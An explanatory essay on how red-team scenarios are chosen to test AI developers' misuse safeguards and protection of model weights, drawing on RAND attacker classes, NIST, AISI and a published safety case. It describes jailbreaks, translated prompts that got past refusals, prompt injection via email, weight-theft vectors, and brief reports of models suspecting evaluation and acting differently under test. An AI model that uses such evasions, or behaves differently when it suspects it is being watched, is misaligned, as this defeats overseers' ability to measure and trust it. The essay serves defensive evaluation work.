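# How representative red-teaming scenarios are chosen to evaluate AI developers' security and misuse safeguards

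## What is being tested, and why can't every attack be tried?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them. A customer may misuse a model, for instance by getting its help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or someone may break into the company to copy the model or tamper with it. Developers build different defences against these two threats. To test the defences, developers and outside evaluators have people, and increasingly AI systems, attack them. Nobody can try every attack, so someone has to choose which ones to try, and what the test can show depends on that choice.

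### Two defences

Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from getting harmful help from an AI model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), and ban accounts. Security measures protect the developer's code, training systems and, above all, the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

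The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models, treats misuse safeguards separately from protection against model theft. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical means of preventing users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model, and expressly excludes protection against theft. Some of these safeguards work inside the system, some control who gets access to it, and some keep the others effective over time. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the American standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction using the terms "unauthorized access" and "unauthorized use". Unauthorized access means getting into something without ever having had permission to enter it, while unauthorized use means using access that the developer legitimately granted for a forbidden purpose,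 as when a paying customer "jailbreaks" a model by prompting it to do things it would otherwise refuse.

Company policies also separate security from misuse safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, lists a dozen of these policies in a table. OpenAI's framework requires both security controls and safeguards for models the company rates as high-risk. Anthropic's has one standard for deployment and another for security, and a model at the company's third risk level may have to meet one or both.

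A good result on one side says very little about the other. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. A perfectly guarded data centre, on the other hand, does nothing about a customer with a credit card and a clever prompt. (Employees who misuse access that their employer gave them fit neither case well, and need scenarios of their own.)

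### Red teams, threat models and scenarios

A red team is a group of people or AI systems asked to defeat safeguards or security measures, in order to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The name comes from American war games, in which a blue team fought a red team playing the enemy. In computer security, the term came to mean specialists who imitate hostile intruders. Google says its own security red team plays nation states, established hacking groups, hacktivists, lone criminals and malicious insiders, and adopts their motives and favourite tools.

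The term "red-teaming" has a looser meaning when applied to AI models. It often means only that a group of testers prompts a chatbot repeatedly until it produces something it shouldn't. Participants in a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agreed that the field had no best practices for this work, according to a 2025 CSET article. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, draws on their interviews and still reports inconsistent testing and a lack of scientific grounding.

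Before it can start, a red team needs a threat model, which describes the attackers under consideration, what they want, what they can do and how they could cause harm. A scenario specifies a single attack, including the attacker, their access and resources, their target and their goal.

A second article from CSET, a survey of 23 red-teaming tools and resources, uses the example of a bank to explain why the threat model matters. The bank hires people to break into its vault to test whether it is secure. If it worries most about cat burglars, it gives them lockpicks and rope. If it worries most about a con man persuading a clerk to open the vault, it gives them personnel files. The equipment for one test can ruin the other, since a visitor carrying lockpicks makes clerks suspicious. So the bank has to decide which threat matters more before the test begins, and if it decides badly, it will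 be reassured about the wrong threat.

In AI too, the threat model determines which tests are fair and what counts as a failure. One of CSET's worked examples is an office assistant that can read and send a company's email, where the threat is an outsider who hides instructions in a message to make the assistant leak data. Another is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice to people who mean no harm. Someone testing for the first problem would have no reason to notice the second.

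Even the wording of the instructions given to red-teamers can affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a request to make the AI behave badly to a named risk with its own list of subcategories. The researchers then ran a simulation in which an AI attacker used the same method throughout and only the instructions changed. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Instructions that defined the harm were associated with lower success, but this result is less certain because the definitions came bundled with five existing templates and were not varied separately. The paper's conclusion that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery"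 seems right, because an exercise mostly finds the kinds of harm its designers thought to ask about.

### How the numbers run away

In a simple scenario, a criminal gang tries to steal the weights of an unreleased model so it can sell them. The gang has a contractor's stolen password, three months and enough money to hire skilled intruders. This scenario specifies an attacker (the gang), access (the password), resources (three months and the money), a target (the weights) and an aim (sale).

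Each combination of these parts is a different scenario. Google's list has five kinds of attacker. Suppose there are also six starting points (from a stranger on the internet to somebody already in the building), four levels of resources, six targets worth attacking and four aims. These modest guesses give 5 × 6 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 2,880 scenarios.

The AI red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks. One team would need about 110 years to get through the list at two weeks per scenario. It would need 36 working weeks at thirty minutes per scenario, but half an hour is too short for a serious attempt to break into anything. Many of the combinations will make no sense, but even if the team discarded nine in ten, it would still need eleven years to test the rest at two weeks each.

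Each scenario can also be carried out in many ways. If the gang's plan has ten steps and there are three ways of doing each, that one scenario contains 59,049 routes (3 to the power of 10). At that rate, all 2,880 scenarios contain about 170 million routes.

Testing for misuse of a released model also involves too many combinations, even though an attempt may take no more than a typed request. Feffer and colleagues crossed five instruction templates with three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. They produced 100 attack prompts from each set and sent them to five models, for 22,500 attacks. They used only one attacking model and one attack method, and adding a second of each would have raised the total to 90,000. Testers can't try every possible request either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. Nearly all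 of these are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that aren't.

Testing also has to be repeated when the system changes. A new version of the model or a changed filter makes earlier results partly out of date, which is one reason CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

AI systems can attempt attacks far more cheaply than people can, and on standard tests they find more weaknesses. Gaikwad (2026) accepts this in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, but argues that it misses the problem. An automated attacker searches a given list of harms more thoroughly, but it cannot detect that a harm is missing from the list.

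In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests from a standard English test set and got no unsafe answers. The same requests, machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Another AI model graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the grades, so the exact rate of 9.3% is unreliable. But testing only in English, however thoroughly, would have missed these failures.

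Gaikwad's older example comes from cryptography. For about two decades academics judged ciphers by their mathematics, and the mathematics held up. Ross Anderson studied cash-machine fraud in 1993 and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures, which more mathematical testing would not have prevented.

### What a failed attack shows

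According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. If a red team fails to get in, the defence may be good, or the team may have lacked time or skill, or tried the wrong attacks. CSET adds that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, when red-teaming only attempts to measure safety and does not by itself improve it.

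A failed attack is still useful evidence. In the bank story, CSET counts a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works, which seems fair. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried to open the vault, for how long, and with what tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a lack of findings as a sign of low risk, since flaws often escape detection, particularly when a red team has little access or few resources.

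NIST therefore recommends comparing the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of the attacker it represents, and making up any shortfall by giving the team extra access or an easier task. It concedes that a company may still be unable to reproduce a serious adversary's infrastructure and rare expertise, and that some realistic tests, such as trying to make a dangerous substance, would be too hazardous or unethical to run.

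### Four kinds of set

A pass is evidence about the attacks the team tried. Whether it is also evidence about untried attacks depends on how they relate to the tried ones, and the team can set up that relationship in four different ways.

Exhaustive coverage means testing every scenario that could occur. A pass would mean that no possible attack works against the system as it stood on the day of the test. This is feasible for something as simple as a four-digit lock, since one person can try all 10,000 codes. It isn't feasible for an AI developer, as the arithmetic above shows.

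A representative set of scenarios has the same mix of attacks that evaluators expect in reality. If they expect nine in ten attempts to come from amateurs, then nine in ten scenarios have amateur attackers. A pass would mean that real attacks will seldom succeed, provided that real attackers behave as the evaluators predicted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) offers a framework of this sort, in which a red-team result is an estimate of some quantity defined against a probabilistic threat model, which assigns a probability to each attack. This method can miss rare attacks, which may well be the ones that matter. If one attack in a thousand comes from a hostile state, a random draw of 100 scenarios will contain no such attack about nine times in ten. Adaptive attackers also have no reason to follow past frequencies, because they study the defence and look for its weakest point.

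A covering set has at least one scenario from every known category or stage of attack. It includes the hostile state however rarely it attacks, so a good covering set is usually a poor representative one. A pass would mean that the defence stopped at least one attack of every known kind. NIST leans towards this approach when it asks developers to record how they selected their threat profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate. Each threat profile combines an attacker, a malicious task, a way of using the model for it and a resulting harm. A defence that passes might still fail against another attack of a known kind, or against a kind that nobody has listed, as with Gaikwad's translated prompts.

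A bounding scenario is at least as hard to defend against as a whole class of others, and a bounding set consists of such scenarios. If defenses hold in a bounding scenario, they should also hold in the rest of its class. For example, if the well-funded gang with the stolen password fails after three months, a poorer gang that starts without the password and otherwise tries the same things should fail too. NIST uses this reasoning for proxy tasks, the harmless tasks that red teams attempt in place of real harm. It wants the proxy to be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, so that a team's failure at the proxy is evidence that the real attack would also fail.

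Of the three feasible kinds, this one could show the most with the fewest tests. But it requires an accurate ranking of attacks by difficulty, and attackers can't always be ranked that way. A cat burglar and a con man, for example, would use different skills to rob the bank, so a vault that stops one may not stop the other.

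## How are misuse scenarios chosen for a released model?

Developers usually start with their own rules when choosing test scenarios. If a usage policy forbids customers from mounting cyberattacks, an obvious test is to pay people to attempt one with the model's help. But the rule doesn't specify which kinds of cyberattack to try, how skilled the attacker should be, or how long the attempt should last. Two publications from 2025 describe how to fill these gaps.

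### From a rule to a scenario

The AI Security Institute divides the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It collects evidence that they work, for example by red-teaming, running automated attacks or testing the system on an existing set of harmful requests. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why. The Institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or at least assess it, and would like developers to publish their justification, with redactions where necessary.

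The first step has the most influence on which scenarios count. In the Institute's example, a policy that users are not allowed to carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out. Under that requirement, a user who manages to carry out such an attack shows that the developer failed, not just that a user misbehaved.

The Institute also recommends that the developer name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. If the requirement covers only novices with little money, the developer has to test its safeguards against a student using a jailbreak copied from a forum, but not against a state agency with a staff of specialists. If a professional hacker then gets past the safeguards after three weeks of work, the developer can reasonably answer that a novice wouldn't have. Without a named attacker, nobody could settle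 whether the safeguards had failed to meet the requirement. But a developer can make its requirement easy to meet by naming a weak attacker, so it also needs to justify its choice.

### Building the set of requests

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the five steps for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here, the claim is that an AI assistant with its safeguards on adds no more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute, which collaborated on the work, presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible path and expects developers to adapt it.

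The attacker in the example is a "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. The developer defends against this attacker with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily patches for newly found weaknesses.

Threat-modelling experts rule out most possible scenarios before anyone writes a test request. They start with a broad category such as cyberattacks, look at what the model can do with its safeguards off, and narrow the category to one pathway, such as writing a computer virus. To justify ignoring everything else, the safety case includes a separate claim that the assistant could push risk above the limit only by helping novices along this pathway.

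The experts then write requests that somebody following the pathway might make, and the red team tries to get useful answers to them. Even one pathway usually has too many routes to list, so Clymer and colleagues allow a "covering subset". It can include requests from every stage of the pathway, in the same proportions as a malicious user's requests. If attackers would ask half their questions while building something, for example, half the requests in the set should come from that stage. The developer can estimate these proportions from expert opinion and from uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much AI assistance improves people's performance at a task.

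This way, the set covers every stage and is also representative. If it had only one request per stage, a stage that needs a single question would get the same weight as one that needs fifty. A random sample might leave out a short stage that the whole attempt depends on.

Showing real requests to a red team may be dangerous, because the red-teamers would learn how to cause the harm. The developer can substitute a lower-risk proxy, but must then argue that the proxy is a fair replacement. Clymer and colleagues suggest showing that the developer trained its safeguards to refuse the proxy as thoroughly as the real requests. NIST's condition was instead that the proxy be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. A proxy could meet that condition and still mislead if the developer had trained its classifiers much harder on the proxy than on the real requests.

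The team that builds the safeguards must not see the requests, or even the specific process that generated them. Otherwise it could tune the safeguards to those requests, and a good score would reveal little about how they handle others. Proxies make this harder because the safeguard team has to know the proxy's subject in order to train on it. The developer therefore needs a fairly strict separation between the people who choose the subject and the people who write the requests.

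Sometimes there are too many routes to harm for even a covering subset to be practical. As a fallback, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to something harmless. Their example is malware. Plenty of legitimate programming resembles the milder kinds of malware, so a classifier that blocks those has to distinguish them from very similar harmless code. If red-teamers can't get help with mild malware, they probably can't get help with blatant malware either.

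Because this is a bounding scenario, someone has to show that the chosen task is the hardest one to defend. A task can be hard to defend for reasons other than its closeness to harmless work. A classifier trained on thousands of malware examples might catch a borderline request but miss a far worse one because its type or language was missing from the training data. Gaikwad's translated requests got through this way, though they were no more harmless than the English originals. Clymer and colleagues ask for experimental evidence or expert judgement that the chosen task is conservative, and experiments across several dissimilar tasks would be much more convincing.

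### Pay, freedoms and the order of requests

A scenario consists of a set of requests and an attacker. When specifying the attacker, Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that any error makes the test overestimate the risk.

The developer recruits its red team from contractors and the public. It hires contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk. It drops those who do much worse than the others, partly to stop them getting bored. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because shareholders gain from a release and so have a reason not to try very hard. Members of the public can take part through a bounty programme, which pays them only for requests they fulfil.

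Red-teamers may word a request however they like, split it into innocent-looking parts, and combine pieces of many answers, because only the information they obtain counts. They can search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would.

Red-teamers also get feedback that no real attacker has. A grader scores each submission from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. They see the score and can try again, perhaps every five minutes, whereas a real attacker might waste weeks acting on a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues considered penalising wrong submissions, which would be more realistic, but this works only if the red-teamers don't already know the answers, and in a long-running test they eventually would. Telling them the answers in advance would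 make the task even easier. The example uses the middle option, unpenalised attempts without the answers, as Anthropic did in one of its bounty programmes.

Red-teamers can take the requests in any order and start with the easiest. A real attacker needs particular answers at particular times, and a single missing one could hold up the whole project. Counting ten easy answers as ten steps towards harm therefore exaggerates the danger. To make the test more realistic, a developer could model the order in which novices would make the requests and assign them in that order, or score red-teamers on their worst stage so that they can't earn all their points from one easy stage.

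Real account bans would leave the red team less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer only simulates them in the main test. It tells the red-teamer when a ban would have happened and adds time to their recorded total. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team isn't allowed to try.

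One of these adjustments could make the safeguards look better in the test than they are. In deployment, the developer patches its safeguards every 24 hours. In the test, it patches them after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak (one method that unlocks nearly any forbidden answer) could otherwise get through the entire set of requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative because experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. But if a novice could use twenty, the developer would patch the jailbreak after three answers in the test and only after all twenty in deployment.

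In 2025, Google DeepMind also described giving its red teams extra advantages, much as NIST recommends. Telling a small team more about the safeguards can partly make up for its size, but it is a poor substitute for the variety of approaches that many users would try. Thirty well-informed experts may all overlook a trick that one of several million users finds by accident, and that user may post it online, where a novice can copy it. Clymer and colleagues accept this point, so the developer they describe keeps testing after release, for months if necessary, and lets the red team search the internet for new jailbreaks.

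Microsoft's AI red team handles the same problem of variety with a standard form for describing attacks, which it calls an ontology. It published the ontology in 2025, after testing more than 100 generative AI products. The form records the system under attack, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness they exploit and the resulting impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who means no harm. Microsoft recommends starting from the impact and working back to the techniques, which helps keep testers from spending all their time on clever tricks with trivial results.

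A form like this helps a team build a covering set because it shows which kinds of scenario the team hasn't tested. For example, a team could easily see that it had tested a product against scammers and careless employees but never against a hostile customer. The form doesn't supply the proportions that Clymer and colleagues want, though, and past attacks on a hundred products can only suggest the weaknesses of the next one.

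### From hours of evasion to expected harm

Each red-teamer in the safety case produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. The developer adds the time lost to bans, combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the total time needed to evade safeguards on r requests. If the first ten requests take a red-teamer five days, E(10) is five days.

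On its own, a figure like this is hard to interpret. Five days might be enough to put off a prankster, but not someone who has planned an attack for a year. An "uplift model" therefore converts the evasion time into expected harm. For any situation, the expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and, using tests of the model's capabilities, for a world with an unguarded assistant. The uplift is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm without any assistant.

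To get p(t) for the guarded assistant, the model stretches the unguarded curve. An attacker who makes Q requests a day would get through r requests in r/Q days if nothing stood in the way. Safeguards lengthen this to r/Q + E(r) days, and the model assumes that the attacker is then exactly as likely to succeed as an unobstructed attacker would be after r/Q days:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

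The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Clymer and colleagues. Suppose attackers would make two requests a day without safeguards, and the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds half a day per request. Each request then takes a full day instead of half a day, so attackers make only as much progress in 90 days as they would have made in 45 without safeguards. Suppose also that ten people a year make an attempt, and each success does $1 billion of damage.

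| Days the attacker invests | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 180 | 10% | 4% | 20% | 8% |

Weighting each chance of success by its share of attempts gives an average of 0.7% without the assistant, 5% with the unguarded one and 1.4% with the guarded one. The expected annual harm is $70 million, $500 million and $140 million respectively. The guarded assistant therefore adds $70 million a year to the harm expected without it, while the unguarded one would add $430 million. If the developer has set its limit on added harm at $100 million a year, it can release the guarded assistant.

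Now suppose the experts' requests were harder to get answered than those real attackers would make, and that each real request takes only a quarter of a day to get past the safeguards. An attacker who spends 90 days now gets 60 days of progress, and one who spends 180 days gets 120. If the chances of success after 60 and 120 days without safeguards are 4% and 12%, and 30-day attempts still fail, expected harm rises to $240 million. The uplift is $170 million, which puts the assistant well over the limit. The two calculations assume the same safeguards and differ only in the choice of requests.

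Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume, for instance, that novices would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. This last assumption could lead to an underestimate of risk, because a capable assistant might lead people to make attempts they would not otherwise have made.

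The model also helps developers decide how quickly they must react when a test has missed something. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, since attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. The developer in the safety case promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, well within that time. This is probably the scheme's best feature, because it can work even if the original request set didn't anticipate the jailbreak, provided that somebody notices the jailbreak and attacks are slow.

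### How much depends on expert judgement

Clymer and colleagues list five pieces of evidence that the red team is competent and motivated, including hiring criteria and pay. Their only evidence that the requests are representative of what attackers would ask is "Expert assessment," with no further detail. The invented example shows that the argument depends heavily on this assessment. Expert assessment also supports the choice of pathway, the numbers in the uplift model and the claim that the model's assumptions are conservative, so a mistake shared by the same experts could affect the entire argument.

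The experts seem hard to replace completely because there is no complete record of what malicious users ask. A developer's logs contain the requests its classifiers caught but not the ones they missed, which matter most. Uplift studies record real questions from people attempting a task, but the participants are volunteers and the task is usually a harmless substitute. An outsider could still use either source to check the experts' judgment.

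Clymer and colleagues say such a case is difficult to make for two kinds of risk. The first is risk with many routes to harm, where a representative set of scenarios is hard to write and the argument has to depend on the fallback of an easy or near-harmless task. The second is risk where harm can follow from a few requests, or within days, so the developer can't react in time. They leave this second problem open.

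Current models make fast harm a more pressing problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, a level at which a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. An attacker with such a model may need very few successful requests. Adding half a day to each would hardly slow them down, and a one-month deadline for repairs might be far too long.

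Choosing a novice attacker has also become harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A red team that is better than any novice gives a cautious estimate of what novices can do, but it may be weaker than a well-funded group. The developer of a model like Mythos 5 could not claim that only novices matter, and would need other scenarios and a stronger red team.

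The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models didn't seem capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its newest models voiced suspicions of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This can distort a safeguard test even if the model has no bad intentions. If it refuses more often when a request looks like part of a test, the red team will overestimate how hard it would be for a real attacker to misuse the model.

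### How OpenAI and Anthropic pick test requests

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes several sets of test requests, built in different ways, none of which is a sample of everyday use. One set consists of conversations based on difficult cases from real traffic, selected because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI introduced this set after earlier models had scored close to the maximum on an older, easier one, and warns that error rates on the new set don't reflect average traffic.

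For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. AI attackers, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a similar hold-out rule, but it holds back the harmful requests themselves rather than an attacker's style. Testing a new style of attack on familiar topics shows whether the model still refuses when the wording is unfamiliar, but it cannot reveal harmful topics missing from the prompt set.

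A fixed set can also make progress look larger than it is. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the system card warns that Sol scores lower on the fixed prompts because they were designed to beat earlier models. If the cyber figures come from the same prompts, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose the attacks. A fair comparison would need attacks aimed equally at both models.

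OpenAI's third method comes closer to simulating a real adversary. AI attackers converse with the model and change tactics based on its answers. If an attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is much harsher than averaging across attempts. A model that resists each attempt 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of resisting a hundred independent attempts (0.99 to the power of 100). The harsher standard is more relevant because a determined attacker needs only one success.

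OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in the released product, so the results measure only one layer of defence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it is worth testing the layers separately. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's next flagship in several configurations before its release in November 2026. On a set of requests for help with evading biological screening, the versions with full safeguards refused every time. When OpenAI switched off the biological classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused. A test of the finished product alone would not have shown that nearly all the refusals depended on the classifiers.

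SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the set. That is a good outcome, but the second result is weaker evidence than the first of how the model would handle similar requests that SecureBio hadn't tried. OpenAI now knew about the failure, so the set was no longer held back from the people building the safeguards.

Anthropic reduces its dependence on the choice of requests in a different way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When Fable's classifiers detect a forbidden request, an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well on cyber tasks as the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model's abilities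 limit the help an attacker can get from any request the classifiers catch, so testers can concentrate on finding requests that the classifiers miss.

Deciding where the classifiers should draw the line still depends on which requests are chosen for testing. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's products, while Anthropic says that its safeguards are just as robust. Both can be true, but they need different evidence. The fall in blocks was measured on requests from people using the products, most of whom presumably mean no harm. Showing that the safeguards are equally robust requires a set of attacks, ideally including many close to the boundary that Anthropic moved.

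In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it is developing "four representative scenarios" to prepare for models that reach its Critical level in biology. It intends to use them for threat modelling and designing safeguards. The scenarios could cover four main routes to harm, or each could be the hardest case in its class, and OpenAI would need a different argument to justify each choice. Four scenarios are too few to reproduce the proportions of different attackers in the whole population.

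## How are theft and sabotage scenarios chosen for a developer's own systems?

To test whether someone could steal its model's weights or tamper with its training, a developer first has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for. It can't start from its usage policy, as it can when choosing misuse scenarios, because thieves and saboteurs haven't agreed to that policy. Much of the recent work on this problem takes its terms from a single publication.

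### Five classes of attacker

The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It matches these classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack.

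| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
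| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

By definition, each class can do everything that the classes below it can. The scale therefore supplies bounding scenarios, because a system that withstands an OC4 attack should also withstand any attack from OC1 to OC3.

OC3 is an awkward case. An employee with a grudge has little money and no team, but may already have access that a criminal gang would spend months trying to get. RAND puts the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 combines the measures needed against both. So a red team that only imitates a gang has tested only part of OC3. (Staff who misuse their own access need separate scenarios.)

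RAND also compiled 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could help someone steal weights, and grouped them into nine categories. The vectors range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building, and most have been used somewhere. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

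The list is not exhaustive, and RAND assumes that states have methods unknown to outside experts. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A sample of known incidents is therefore a poor basis for a representative set of scenarios, because it will contain too many attacks by people who got caught.

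### How the choice of attacker narrows the list

RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and judged whether the vector would bring the attackers closer to the weights. RAND then generally placed each protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector that the measure counters.

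Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer that wants protection only up to OC3 can leave those eight out and consider at most 30.

The options for other parts of the scenario narrow faster. Choosing an attacker class fixes the kind of attacker and the level of resources, which reduces the 2,880 invented scenarios counted earlier to 144. If the developer then considers only theft of the weights for one purpose, six remain, one for each starting point.

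Each of the six still contains many routes, because real attackers chain vectors together. Even if an attack used exactly three different vectors in sequence, 38 vectors would allow 50,616 sequences and 30 would allow 24,360. Dropping eight vectors therefore removes only about half the sequences, though most of them would make no sense anyway. A red team could reasonably start with a covering set that tries each of the 30 vectors once, but this would reveal little about how the vectors work in combination, which RAND's scores don't measure either.

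The scores are also least reliable for OC4 and OC5, where a developer needs them most. Experts agreed far less about these categories than about OC1 to OC3, and their answers varied especially on whether attackers could draw on a large stock of unknown software flaws. RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of expert opinion, not mathematical averages.

Scenarios built around a weak attacker can leave out a real threat. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore pass every SL2 test and still lose its model weights to an unhappy engineer.

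The choice of scenarios also depends on which asset is being protected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. It keeps the five attacker classes and the nine categories but lists 44 vectors, six of them new. It also renames the original security levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adds ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks its weights are the more likely target.

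The new list has six more vectors than the old one, and the mix has changed too. The four categories that deal with breaking into software, accounts and access controls fell from 15 vectors to 10, while the three that cover human sources, physical entry, and surveillance or hard-to-reach networks grew from 15 to 25. The lists differ because of what the thief has to take. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a strict limit on how fast data can leave the building is a good defence, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from explaining a training method in conversation.

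Experts in the 2026 study rated the human routes as highly feasible for every attacker class, from OC1 upwards, so choosing a weaker attacker narrows the list much less for know-how than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that their catalogue is incomplete and recommend it as a starting point for a company's own threat model.

### Imitating a state

After choosing an attacker, the developer needs a red team that can imitate it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies can generally hire red teams able to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at great expense. No commercial service can fully imitate OC5 attackers.

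A red team of ten people working for three months puts in 2.5 person-years. By RAND's definitions, an OC4 operation can use 100 person-years, and an OC5 operation that lasts two years can use 2,000. Money alone wouldn't close the gap, because OC5 attackers also have infrastructure that a state has built up over decades and can do things that would be illegal for a contractor, such as tapping phone networks.

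The usual substitute is to give the red team some of what a state would probably obtain. Gekker and colleagues propose giving it an employee's credentials, the kind of network access an unknown software flaw would provide, entry to the building, and detailed knowledge of the system. RAND's SL3 already includes some of this help. It calls for a well-funded, elite outside team with access to designs and code, and with more access to systems than an ordinary intruder would have.

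Granting testers access greatly reduces the testing needed. A state could get an employee's login by bribery, deception or hacking a home computer, and a single test that starts with the login covers what could happen after any of these. In the earlier example of a gang's ten-step plan, access that replaces the first four steps would cut the number of routes from 59,049 to 729.

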